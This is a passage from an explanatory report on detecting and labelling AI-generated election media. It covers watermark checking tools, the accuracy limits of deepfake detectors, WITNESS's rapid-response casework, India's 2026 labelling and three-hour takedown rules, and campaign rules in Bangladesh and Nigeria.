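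For now, companies let the public use a decoder without releasing it. The user uploads a file to the company's server and gets a result. The company can limit how many files each person submits, which slows down anyone probing the decoder. Gowal and colleagues mention this kind of restriction as a defence.

It is a sensible compromise, but it has drawbacks for honest users. A fact-checker can't inspect the evidence behind the answer, and she has to send a possibly sensitive recording to a foreign company. According to Rijo, Google's site deletes the upload once it returns a result but keeps a digital signature of the file for 24 hours. OpenAI says it doesn't store files submitted for checking unless the law requires it.

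The limits also hinder what may be the best use of watermarks. Susser and colleagues argue that marks are better suited to measuring how much AI content circulates in a media system than to judging individual files, and compare this to testing wastewater for disease. An election observer could, for example, check 50,000 public posts and track the share of marked images from week to week, even if the decoder missed some. Google's terms prohibit bulk checking by software, so an outside group can't do this through its site. For private WhatsApp groups, there is no collection of posts to sample.

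### Who can read which mark

In August 2026, new laws in California and the European Union began to require large AI companies to offer the public a way to check for their own output. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked at whether 13 companies had done so. They chose companies with enough users to fall under the Californian law:

- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
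- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok

Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that identified every image made with its own company's tool. This is a strict standard because a single miss counts as a failure, but a company's own output is also the easiest case for it to check. The test also left out smaller services, which a forger who wants a cheap voice clone could easily use.

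Access has improved since then. In early October, Google opened its SynthID Detector site to users worldwide, after more than a year in which only selected testers could use it. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, points out that it is the first of these tools to read several companies' marks in one place. The main public options in late 2026 are:

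| Checking tool | Marks it can read | File types | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video, audio | Google, Apple or OpenAI account; daily limits; no bulk checks |
| Gemini app | Google | Images, video, audio | Google account; 100 MB per file; videos under 90 seconds; about 10 checks per media type a day |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images, audio | One file at a time |
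| Meta's detector | Meta | Images, video, audio | Preview version; 50 MB for video |
| TikTok's detector | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Images, video | Preview version; 20 MB for images, 100 MB for video |

Several of these tools also read Content Credentials, so a positive result may come from a manifest rather than a watermark.

Account requirements and the data needed to upload files may hinder watermark checks more than fees do. OpenAI doesn't charge for checks through its programming interface, and it lets newsrooms and fact-checkers apply for higher limits, though it doesn't promise to grant them. Simons asked Google about checking files without logging in, and the company confirmed that users need an account with one of the three big firms. Most working journalists have one, so uploading a 90-megabyte video over a prepaid 3G connection is a bigger problem, and compressing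 the video first could damage the watermark.

Language doesn't affect a watermark in an image's pixels, and Google offers its image and video checks in every language and country that the Gemini app supports. Text watermarks are more limited. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's writing only for users in the EU, although business customers elsewhere can turn the watermark on. Its published detection rates cover the EU's 24 official languages and range from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish at the basic strength, with a 1% false-positive rate. They don't cover Hausa, Bengali or Hindi. OpenAI also restricts the text detector to approved research institutions, so a newsroom in Dhaka or Kano could not use it to check a forged party statement.

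For the forged voice note, a fact-checker would probably start with the SynthID site, which accepts six audio formats and covers four companies, and then try Meta's. Both checks would take a few minutes on a decent connection. If the forger used a cloning service that neither site covers, she would find no watermark and would still have to spend the rest of the day checking the note by other means.

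## The case for detection tools and expert help

When a recording has no signature or watermark, a fact-checker can only examine the recording itself. WITNESS, the human rights group that helped look for the AI companies' public detectors, expects this to remain the norm. In *TRIED*, a WITNESS report, anlen and Wojciak argue that provenance standards are promising but cannot cover everything because of implementation problems and unequal access.

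Checkers can often verify photos and video without a detector. They can search for earlier copies of a photo, compare a street with satellite images, or look for other people's footage of the same event. These methods don't help with a recording of an alleged private phone call, which has no images to compare and usually no earlier copy. For such recordings, as anlen and Wojciak point out, a detector is often the main tool a checker has.

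She also needs someone who can interpret the result. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a case from Mexico. Journalists ran two versions of a photo of President López Obrador, one showing him with the drug lord El Chapo, through several public detectors. The results contradicted one another, and one tool reported the original as manipulated. Forensic experts with better tools then settled the question.

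### From a recording to a score

A developer builds a detector from thousands of recordings that people have labelled genuine or fake. Software converts each recording into numbers that describe it, and training sets a weight for each number so that fakes tend to score high and genuine recordings low. The detector then computes these numbers for a new recording, uses the weights to combine them into a score, and compares the score with a threshold.

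Suppose a very simple voice detector takes two measurements, each between 0 and 1: how much high-frequency sound is missing (*h*) and how regular the pauses are (*p*). Training has produced this rule, and the detector flags any clip that scores above 0.5:

score = 0.6*h* + 0.4*p*

A clean recording of a real speech might have *h* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3, for a score of 0.18. If someone sends the same speech down an ordinary phone line, which cuts off the higher frequencies, *h* might rise to 0.9. That raises the score to 0.66, and the detector flags a genuine speech as fake. Real detectors use far more measurements, most of which have no simple name, but they can go wrong in the same way. A score of 0.66 also doesn't mean that the clip has a 66% chance of being fake.

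Compression can cause detectors to miss fakes and to flag authentic photos. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes how YouTube and Facebook compress videos so aggressively that they wipe out the faint traces a detector looks for. JPEG compression divides a photo into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) warns that a detector can easily mistake the resulting pattern for signs of forgery.

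The training data also determines which people the detector handles badly:

- **Language.** In *SpeechFake* (2025), researchers trained two detectors on English and Chinese speech and tested them on 46 languages. Early in training, both did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar languages, especially French and Hindi, even though they had already seen every voice generator in the test. With longer training, the one built on a model that had processed many languages did well on most of them.
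- **Accent.** Kumar, Verma and More (2025), in *IndieFake Dataset*, argue that detectors trained on the usual collections struggle in South Asia, and recorded 50 Indian speakers of English to help fill the gap.
- **Age.** Detectors were less likely to catch fake speech from older speakers in *SCDF* (2025), a test in five European languages. Many of the politicians whom forgers imitate are not young.
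- **Skin colour.** Experts who examined the training data of popular detectors found mostly white faces, anlen and Wojciak report, and other people's genuine videos were more likely to get the label "fake".

Some tools avoid part of this problem by checking whether the voice or face in a clip behaves as it does in verified samples of the supposed speaker. Because they don't look for resemblance to the fakes in a training set, as general detectors do, they can help against a human impersonator, who leaves no trace of AI.

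*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes an elaborate check of a leaked recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, in which one team made its own AI clone of his voice and compared it with the recording. This method takes considerable skill and enough genuine speech to work from. A president has given hundreds of hours of speeches, but a local journalist or a polling agent may have no public recordings, which makes this comparison impossible.

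### What a flag is worth

Suppose an election desk receives 1,000 clips, of which 120 are fake. Its detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips.

- It flags 96 of the 120 fakes (0.80 × 120) and misses 24.
- It also flags 88 of the 880 genuine clips (0.10 × 880).
- Of the 184 flagged clips, 96 are fake, so a flag is right about 52% of the time.

An editor who published every flag as a debunk would be wrong almost half the time. The detector is still useful because the desk can concentrate on the 184 flagged clips instead of all 1,000. Only about 3% of the 816 clips it didn't flag are fake.

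The 10% false-positive rate in this example is fair to detectors. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested published detectors on real, unaltered political footage. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives, but the rates on this footage were between 10.6% and 15.1%. At 15.1%, only about 42% of flags in the example would be correct.

The value of a flag also depends heavily on where the clips come from. The same detector gives very different results in three settings:

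| Source of 1,000 clips | Fakes among them | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that experienced checkers already suspect | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| The election desk's inbox | 120 | 96 | 88 | 52% |
| A platform's political posts | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

This is a good argument for giving detectors to fact-checkers before using them to label everything automatically. A second detector also helps. If its errors were independent of the first one's, about 90% of the clips that both flagged would be fake. In practice, the same loud music or heavy compression can cause errors in both, so the share is lower.

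### Clean English and everything else

The best voice detectors are now extremely accurate on clean English speech. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), a report from the winning company, gives the full October 2026 results from Podonos's public leaderboard for audio detectors. The test had 4,524 short clips, half of them fakes made with about 25 voice generators. Neural Defend's two detectors got 99.93% right, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Thirteen of the 28 systems scored above 95%, compared with two of eight in May.

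Results varied widely by tool. Among the commercial systems, false-positive rates ranged from 0.1% to 53.7%. Nine of the eleven systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, not much better than guessing, and one of them labeled every clip fake. But another downloadable system, pellav2, reached 96%, so a newsroom without a budget may still be able to use a good detector if it knows which one to pick.

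These clips were much easier to classify than a forwarded voice note. Podonos has also prepared versions that imitate phone calls, but had no results for them by November. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to shared media. It uses more than 28 hours of real and fake speech of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, collected from seven platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It tests eleven research detectors and reports the *equal error rate*, which is the share of fakes a detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine clips. Random guessing would give 50%.

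| Detector | Laboratory test | All shared clips | English only | Hindi only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.9% | 41.9% | 33.7% | 37.4% |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.5% | 40.5% | 45.0% | 42.8% |
| ALLM4ADD | 0.4% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

All eleven detectors had error rates of 40% to 50% on the shared clips. The rates were hardly higher for Hindi than for English, which suggests that language was not the main problem. Platform processing, background noise and unfamiliar voice generators could cause errors in any language. But the Hindi sample was small, and Li and colleagues warn against relying on the figures for less common languages. They also didn't test the leading commercial detectors from the Podonos table, so it's unclear from these two studies how much of the gap a better detector would close.

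In *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* (DW Innovation, August 2025), journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran ten audio samples through three free services that a reporter might use. Hiya's detector got four right and three wrong, and gave no clear answer on the other three. Deepfake Total got seven right and one wrong. DeepFake-O-Meter offers six audio models, which sometimes gave the same clip scores as far apart as 0.1% and 99%. Ten samples are too few to rank the services. Still, Hiya's result is far below the 99.1% it scored in the Podonos test a year later. Its detector may well have improved, but Deutsche Welle's samples also included several languages and clips that mixed real and artificial speech.

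Spliced recordings are a separate problem because a forger may need to change only one sentence of a real speech. *SPADE* (2026) tested tools that try to locate the fake part. The tools performed well on familiar material but deteriorated quickly with new noise, languages or voice generators.

Video is difficult even without a language barrier. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real, mostly American political incidents. Most of the items were fake, so labelling every item "fake" would have been correct for about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four of the nine commercial tools tested on images beat that figure, but none of the three tested on videos did.

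Accuracy is a harsh measure in such a lopsided collection, so the researchers also calculated how often a detector gave a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. By this measure, where guessing gets 50%, the best commercial tool reached 96% on images and 78% on videos. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, did best on videos, with 85%. Much stronger general-purpose models have come out since, so a reporter using one today may get better results.

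African languages are largely missing from this research. The *ML-ITW* clips include none, and two other recent collections include no African or South Asian languages. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese speech after various kinds of media processing, and *BabelFake* (2026) covers five European languages. The best evidence about detectors in Africa therefore comes from individual cases, many of which have gone through WITNESS.

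### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to connect local journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups with forensic experts. A partner who can't settle a case refers the file to WITNESS. Teams from universities and companies then examine it with their own detectors, which are often better than those available to the public, and add their own judgement. WITNESS explains the findings in plain language, including any reasons for uncertainty, and the partner decides what to publish.

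The experts work without pay, so the Force can't take every case. It concentrates on recordings that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*. It also focuses on some of the most difficult cases. During the pilot, about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips and studied six in depth, WITNESS told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

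anlen and Wojciak reviewed the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviewed experts and fact-checkers. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* gives the main figures:

- African partners sent in 30% of the cases, Asian and European partners 28% each, and Latin American partners 14%.
- 64% were audio recordings, 31% videos and 5% images.
- In 36%, the detectors gave no reliable result.
- In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts.

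The review drew on a little over 40 cases, according to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, so the 36% is probably about 15 recordings and the African share about a dozen. The Force also picks hard cases, so its failure rate is a poor estimate for ordinary clips. But these experts had some of the best tools available, and a small newsroom with a free detector would probably have failed more often on the same files.

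The failures had fairly ordinary causes. One video seemed to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, but its quality was too poor for the detectors to be useful. Loud music covered the traces experts hoped to find in a recording attributed to Georgia's president. In an alleged call between an Indian politician and an influencer, the two voices overlapped. A leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures had several of these problems at once.

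One recording from Sudan's civil war was a walkie-talkie transmission in which military leaders supposedly ordered attacks on civilians. Radio traffic has different frequencies from the speech the detectors were trained on, and their results were inconclusive. In another Sudanese case, the tool couldn't process the local language.

Partners often can't get the original file either. Wojciak and anlen report that in 2025 the Force received a supposed WhatsApp recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales that someone had played on one device and recorded on another. It also received a video of an air strike in Tehran that someone had filmed from a monitor. Many video detectors analyze only faces, so they can't help with explosions even when the original file is available.

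Human experts caught some of the detectors' mistakes. Before Ghana's last general election, a detector wrongly flagged a recording of the president, and the Force's team noticed the error. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a detector flagged a video as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and circled a detail in red. The experts recognised these as ordinary edits. A native Spanish speaker with training in linguistics helped confirm that the Morales recording was genuine, partly from its rhythm and grammar.

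That last example also shows where the Force is weakest. Detectors did worse with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Experts who didn't know the language or the local context had to rely on the detectors alone, so they couldn't spot errors in the cases where errors were most likely. A local linguist might therefore add more than another forensic laboratory abroad.

WITNESS has since started its first regional Force, for Brazil's 2026 election. India's fact-checkers have their own tipline, but most African newsrooms still depend on the global volunteers.

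### The six parts of TRIED

From this casework, WITNESS developed the TRIED benchmark (short for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection"). It is a checklist for judging detectors, and the longer version of the report, anlen and Wojciak's *TRIED* (2025), sets out detailed questions. In brief, the six parts are:

| Part | What to ask | Why it matters in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world performance | Does the detector work on compressed files, noise, music and overlapping voices? | These problems defeated even expert teams |
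| Transparency and explanation | Does it give reasons, and a warning when a file is unlike its training data? | Fact-checkers often can't interpret a bare confidence score |
| Accessibility | Can the intended users afford it and run it on a weak connection? | One voice tool required knowledge of the programming language Python |
| Fairness and representation | Did developers train and test it on the relevant languages, accents and skin tones? | Darker skin and compression together hindered the analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video |
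| Durability | Who updates it, and when will they withdraw it? | An outdated detector can miss new kinds of fakes |
| Fit with other checks | Does it support the rest of an investigation? | Experts needed other methods in a third of cases |

TRIED is most useful as a list of questions to ask a vendor. A newsroom that asked only about accuracy could end up with a tool that needs a fast connection, or one whose price rises once enough people depend on it, a trend anlen and Wojciak have noticed. TRIED doesn't produce a score or set a pass mark, so two newsrooms could use it and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

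Some of the six goals conflict. A detector that works offline would help a reporter in a town with poor internet access, but it would also let forgers test their work, as a published watermark decoder would. Detailed information about a detector's training data would help checkers understand the detector's limits and help forgers find its weak spots. anlen and Wojciak recommend telling users in general terms what a detector covers, without publishing the specific patterns it looks for.

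### Training on local recordings

Supporters of detection reasonably argue that many detectors did badly in these tests because they had never been trained on similar recordings, and that developers can fix this. An early demonstration used Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated that year. Existing open-source detectors performed poorly on it but improved significantly after further training on similar material.

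In a more recent study, Li and colleagues trained one detector design on eight collections of speech and tested each version on their shared clips. The version trained on an old laboratory collection had an equal error rate of 49.4%. The rate fell to 27.7% for the version trained on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech recorded outside the laboratory. Changing only the training data produced this large gain, but at a 27.7% error rate, a flag at the election desk would be right only about 26% of the time.

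Collecting suitable data may take fewer resources than it seems. *Bridging the Gap* estimated a platform's compression settings from a small set of uploaded videos and applied the same compression to its training data. The detectors performed about as well as ones trained on videos that had passed through the platform. A university in Dhaka or Lagos could try the same with clips forwarded through WhatsApp. Casework can also supply examples. After noisy recordings arrived from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of the Force's teams updated their models to handle background sound.

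Researchers in South Asia have begun to collect real and fake speech in local languages. *BanglaFake* (Fahad, Asif and Sikder, 2025), assembled at the University of Dhaka, contains 13,796 real and 12,796 fake utterances in Bengali. Thirty native speakers rated the fakes' naturalness at 3.4 on average, on a scale that normally runs to five, so a detector trained on them might miss a more convincing clone. *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026) covers several Indian languages, including Bengali, Hindi and Tamil.

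India's government is also paying for detectors. In July 2026, a minister told parliament that it had approved 13 projects, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (IANS, 2026). They include Saakshya, a detection system from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras; AI Vishleshak, which looks for forged audio and video; and a real-time voice detector from the institute in Kharagpur. The announcement included attendance figures for awareness workshops but no error rates for the detectors.

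Software developers in Abuja, Nigeria, are building AI tools for Dubawa, a West African fact-checking project of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes tools that help local media and the public separate true from false information, especially in African news. This task is broader than detecting a cloned voice, and such tools may be more useful for checking old footage with a new caption.

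None of these Indian or Nigerian tools is among the 28 systems in the October Podonos table. Their developers could enter, since Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* accepts results from anyone who runs a detector on its public files. But the files are all in English, so a good score would be of little use to a radio producer in Kano checking a voice note in Hausa. She would need the detector's false-positive rate on genuine Hausa recordings that had passed through a few phones.

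## The case for compulsory labelling

The producer in Kano would need a Hausa detector less often if the law made every voice-cloning service mark its output. Most marking is still voluntary, so a company that puts picture quality first can skip it. If the law required marking of every company, it would at least no longer be a commercial disadvantage.

Voluntary schemes also split the work among organisations that don't answer to one another. A toolmaker can mark a file but can't stop a platform from deleting the mark. A platform can show a label, but often only if the tool or the uploader has disclosed that the file is synthetic. A political party can ignore both. Supporters of compulsory labelling argue that only a law can put duties on all three at once. The aim has support outside government. In a submission on India's draft rules, WITNESS (2025) welcomed the intention to act.

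### India's rules of February 2026

India has gone further than Bangladesh or Nigeria. On 10 February 2026 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published new duties for *intermediaries*, the legal term for companies that host or carry other people's content. The official text, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), applies to "synthetically generated information", which has to meet three conditions:

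- It is sound, a picture or video. Plain text doesn't count, according to the ministry's guidance.
- Someone used a computer to create or alter it "artificially or algorithmically".
- It appears real, and it shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing.

The definition doesn't mention AI, so a video altered by hand in ordinary editing software could qualify. Old footage with a new caption would not, because nobody altered the footage. The rules also exempt translation and accessibility work that doesn't change the substance, and routine or good-faith editing that doesn't change the meaning, such as brightening a photo of a results sheet. Changing a 3 on that sheet to an 8 would not be exempt, because it changes the meaning.

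A harder case is a party using a cloned voice to dub its leader's Hindi speech into Tamil, because this translates the speech but also generates a new recording. In *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates expects similar trouble with satire and re-enactments, since some viewers may think a clip is real when others see an obvious joke.

The rules ban some synthetic media outright. Tool providers and platforms must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sharing unlawful material. This includes anything that misrepresents a real person's voice or statements, or a real event, in a way that is likely to deceive. The duty to label covers only synthetic media that people may lawfully share, so a forged recording like the one of Atiku Abubakar would be illegal in India with or without a label.

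That lawful material must carry:

- a visible label that viewers can easily notice or, for sound, a spoken disclosure at the start
- permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, "to the extent technically feasible", with a unique identifier that points to the tool that made the file.

Intermediaries must not enable anyone to remove either. Before publishing a post, large social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and show a label if the answer or the check confirms that it is.

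The spoken disclosure makes sense where people hear recordings on someone else's phone. Passengers in a minibus, for example, would hear the warning without seeing the screen. But the warning is in the first three seconds, so anyone who can trim the recording can remove it.

The rules legally require the first two of the five links in the chain (the tool marks the file, and the mark survives) and the platform's share of the next two. They don't give fact-checkers the right to use a company's decoder.

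### Which parts were in force by August

India's rules on AI content came into force on 20 February 2026, according to the gazette, the government's official record, but several newspapers wrongly described them as proposals that August. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described the new removal deadline as part of a draft. A day later, Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, wrote that platforms would have to meet it "if these changes take effect". MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), from 26 February, corrected some references to criminal statutes but did not change the duties or the date. On 6 August, a minister described the deadline and the labels to parliament as existing requirements, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

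The confusion may come from a separate set of amendments that really was a draft. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), dated 30 March, lists the February rules among the changes already made. The draft would require platforms to obey the ministry's written advisories and guidelines, and would extend government oversight to news that ordinary users post. In April the ministry added a stricter disclosure rule for AI content to the draft, according to NDTV's *Meity Ministry Of Electronics And Information Technology*. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that on 22 August the part about advisories was still a proposal, which the ministry was considering bringing into force separately.

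Making advisories binding could matter a good deal for labelling, because the ministry could then specify the size or wording of a label by letter, provided the letter stayed within existing law. The government already uses advisories widely. In November 2026 it sent one to streaming services and news sites, less than two weeks after issuing similar directions to satellite channels, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). The advisory covers AI-generated content and includes a request that publishers time-stamp their visuals, which might do more than an AI label to stop old footage from passing as new.

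### Removal within three hours

The February rules cut every deadline for dealing with unlawful content and complaints:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A request to remove most other kinds of banned content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
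| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a government information page, lists impersonation among the complaints with a two-hour limit. A candidate whose voice someone has cloned may therefore not need an official's help.

The main penalty for a platform is the loss of legal protection. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act shields intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they exercise due diligence. Under the new rules, a large platform fails that test if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic media that breaks the rules. Somebody still has to sue or prosecute the platform over the content, and the platform then has to defend itself without that protection. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the rules don't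 define "knowingly" or specify whether a platform could lose protection simply because its software missed a fake.

Free-speech advocates object that a platform with three hours to act will remove content before considering whether it is lawful. Singh lists parody, satire and political commentary among the lawful material at risk. The incentives do support this objection. A platform may lose its protection if it leaves up an unlawful clip, but it has no comparable reason to fear removing too much, because the rules expressly say that removing content in compliance with them doesn't endanger that protection.

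The government replies that 36 hours was too slow once a clip had gone viral. This argument is strong for elections. If a forged recording appears at 8 p.m. on Monday and an official sends a notice at once, the new deadline expires at 11 p.m. that night, while the old one would have expired at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, when voting might already have begun.

Officials also point to safeguards. Each notice must give reasons, and any official who sends one needs written authorisation. A police officer who sends one must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. Digital India, a government programme, says earlier changes, from November 2025, make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable". If a platform fails to resolve a user's complaint, the user can take it to a central appeals body.

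These safeguards should stop a junior officer from sending notices on a whim, but they do little to correct a mistake in time. Suppose the clip was satire. The platform removes it on Monday night, its maker complains on Tuesday, and the platform has up to seven days to answer. By then, the votes have been counted. The authorised officials also work for governments whose parties may be contesting the election.

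Nobody outside the government can easily tell how often this happens. The August statement to parliament mentions Sahyog, a portal through which agencies across India send removal notices, but it doesn't give the number of notices or list any fines or platforms that have lost their protection. Publishing the number of notices and the reason for each would help show whether the content removed under the deadline is mostly forgeries or jokes.

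### Rules for campaigns

India's election commission has a separate labelling rule for political parties. Before the state election in Bihar, it required them to mark synthetic campaign material with words such as "AI-Generated" covering at least 10% of the frame, according to Abrar and Islam in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*. On a phone screen 15 centimetres tall, a full-width label would have to be at least 1.5 centimetres high.

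The ministry's draft had the same 10% requirement, but the final rules require only a "prominent" label. The flexible wording suits formats the drafters didn't foresee. A fixed share is easier to enforce, since a rival party or a fact-checker can measure it from a screenshot. Abrar and Islam don't mention a deadline, a penalty or a case under the election label.

Bangladesh's campaign code for its parliamentary election of 12 February 2026 bans the use of AI "with dishonest intent" in any election matter, but doesn't require a label. It also bars parties, candidates and people acting for them from spreading false or defamatory content, AI-made or not, to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation.

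Abrar and Islam of the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab documented more than 800 AI-generated videos in the first half of January, most of them unlabelled. In one, an old man in a market says he will vote for the Bangladesh Nationalist Party because it will give people like him welfare cards. A viewer thanked the AI-generated man in the comments.

It's unclear whether this video breaks the code. An election commission official told Abrar and Islam that "dishonest intent" mainly means spreading false information. A committee could decide that an invented voter is false information, or that he merely expresses an opinion that many real voters hold. Under a labelling rule, it wouldn't have to judge the maker's intent, because the missing label would itself be a breach. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, said the commission should have issued explicit instructions to label AI content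 and still had time to do so. The best argument for requiring labels rather than banning deception is probably that an official with little time and no forensic help can apply a labelling rule more easily, at least when the maker admits using AI or the signs of AI are obvious.

The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) judged the election credible but found 161 AI-generated videos. Over half promoted the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami and a fifth promoted the BNP. The rest, at most about 50, contained fabricated statements or politicians' cloned voices. The observers describe this use of AI as "prohibited by law", but the code prohibited AI-made promotion only if it was dishonest or misleading.

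Bangladesh does have a record of enforcement. Committees with the powers of a magistrate handled more than 510 cases, which included disputes between party supporters as well as breaches of the code. They mostly issued warnings, but they fined at least 55 people and referred 15 cases to the police. The observers don't identify any of these cases as involving AI. The violations they describe are largely physical, such as oversized campaign materials and forbidden sound systems, which an official can see or hear from the street. The observers also found that the authorities enforced the campaign rules unevenly, which fed perceptions of bias.

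Nigeria votes in early 2027, and its preparations are at an earlier stage. allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report from late November, describes plans by the Independent National Electoral Commission for a unit to monitor AI threats and detect deepfakes, but doesn't mention a duty to label. The commission announced the unit after people spotted apparently AI-generated photos in its preliminary voter register. The new staff may therefore have to check the register and the campaign at the same time, with little more than two months before the vote.

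| Rules | Who looks for breaches | Who decides | How fast | Enforcement on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's platform rules | Platforms, complainants and officials | Courts or authorised officials for removal orders; platforms for complaints | 3 hours after an order; 2 hours to 7 days after a complaint | No figures in the August statement to parliament |
| Bangladesh's campaign code | The election commission's monitoring cell, police, fact-checkers and the public | Adjudication committees, some by summary trial | No fixed limit in the observers' account | At least 55 people fined and 15 cases sent to police, none identified as AI cases |
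| Nigeria's announced unit | The election commission | Not specified | Not specified | None reported |

### Whom a labelling duty reaches

Labelling laws work best on people whom the authorities can find. A party has an address, a candidate can lose a seat, and a large platform has lawyers and revenue. In Bangladesh, candidates had to give details of their official social media accounts to the election commission, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield*. But EU observers found that parties used official pages mainly to promote themselves, while unofficial supporters' accounts attacked opponents. The main spreaders of disinformation were influencers and deceptive media accounts, some outside the country.

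Abrar and Islam spoke to the administrator of three pages in their study, including one that posted AI campaign videos. The administrator wanted an Islamic party in power and claimed to have no direct financial motive, though the pages earned money. The code's ban on misleading content requires proof that a person acted on behalf of a candidate, which would be hard to establish in a case like this. India's rules avoid this problem by placing the duty to label on the tool and the platform, whoever the user is.

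Compulsory labelling still can't do much about a careful forger. He can run a voice-cloning model on his own computer, where no company has to add a mark, and answer "no" when a platform asks whether the clip is synthetic. The platform then has to rely on watermarks and detectors to check his answer. A legal duty to check doesn't make these tools more accurate, and it makes platforms run detectors on ordinary posts, where most flags are likely to be wrong. Nishith Desai Associates worry that platforms will label too much to protect themselves, until users stop noticing the labels.

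Messaging apps are a harder case. The law firm thinks the final rules may cover them, because the text includes services that merely enable people to transmit or share synthetic media. Digital Policy Alert's *India*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, also lists messaging services among those covered. Encrypted apps could still make some checks, such as reading a file's manifest on the sender's phone before encrypting the file. The ban on enabling people to remove marks might also require apps to stop deleting metadata when they compress pictures. That could be the rules' most valuable effect, because so much news in India arrives by WhatsApp, but the text doesn't settle whether apps must keep the metadata.

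A small country has less power over foreign companies than a large one. India requires platforms to appoint grievance officers, so people there have someone to complain to. In Bangladesh, only TikTok had a formal agreement with the election commission, and Google had no election team for the country. EU observers found the platforms slow to respond to disinformation.

Nigeria has problems of both kinds. Lois Ugbede of the fact-checking project Dubawa told Deutsche Welle that parties there already use inflated crowds to exaggerate their support. A compulsory label would suit this case well, because the party is easy to identify. Akintunde Babatunde, who heads the Centre for Journalism, Innovation and Development, described a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. A labelling law wouldn't help the journalists who filmed him. Their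 genuine clips would have no AI label, but the lawmaker could say that a forger had illegally left it off.

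## The case that most election falsehoods lie outside these schemes

A party that wants to exaggerate its support can post an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd, which a labelling law would cover, or a photo of somebody else's rally from three years ago, which needs no AI label.

Sceptics argue that most election deception resembles the old photo. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founding board director of the policy group Tech Global Institute, argued this in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms* (2024). She wrote that nearly half of the false information in Bangladesh's January 2024 election involved cheapfakes, and less than 2% involved deepfakes. Platforms were still writing rules and building labels specifically for AI, and handled edited clips and miscaptioned videos under a patchwork of other policies. Diya wanted a single policy on manipulated media, based on the harm a post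 could do rather than the tool used to make it.

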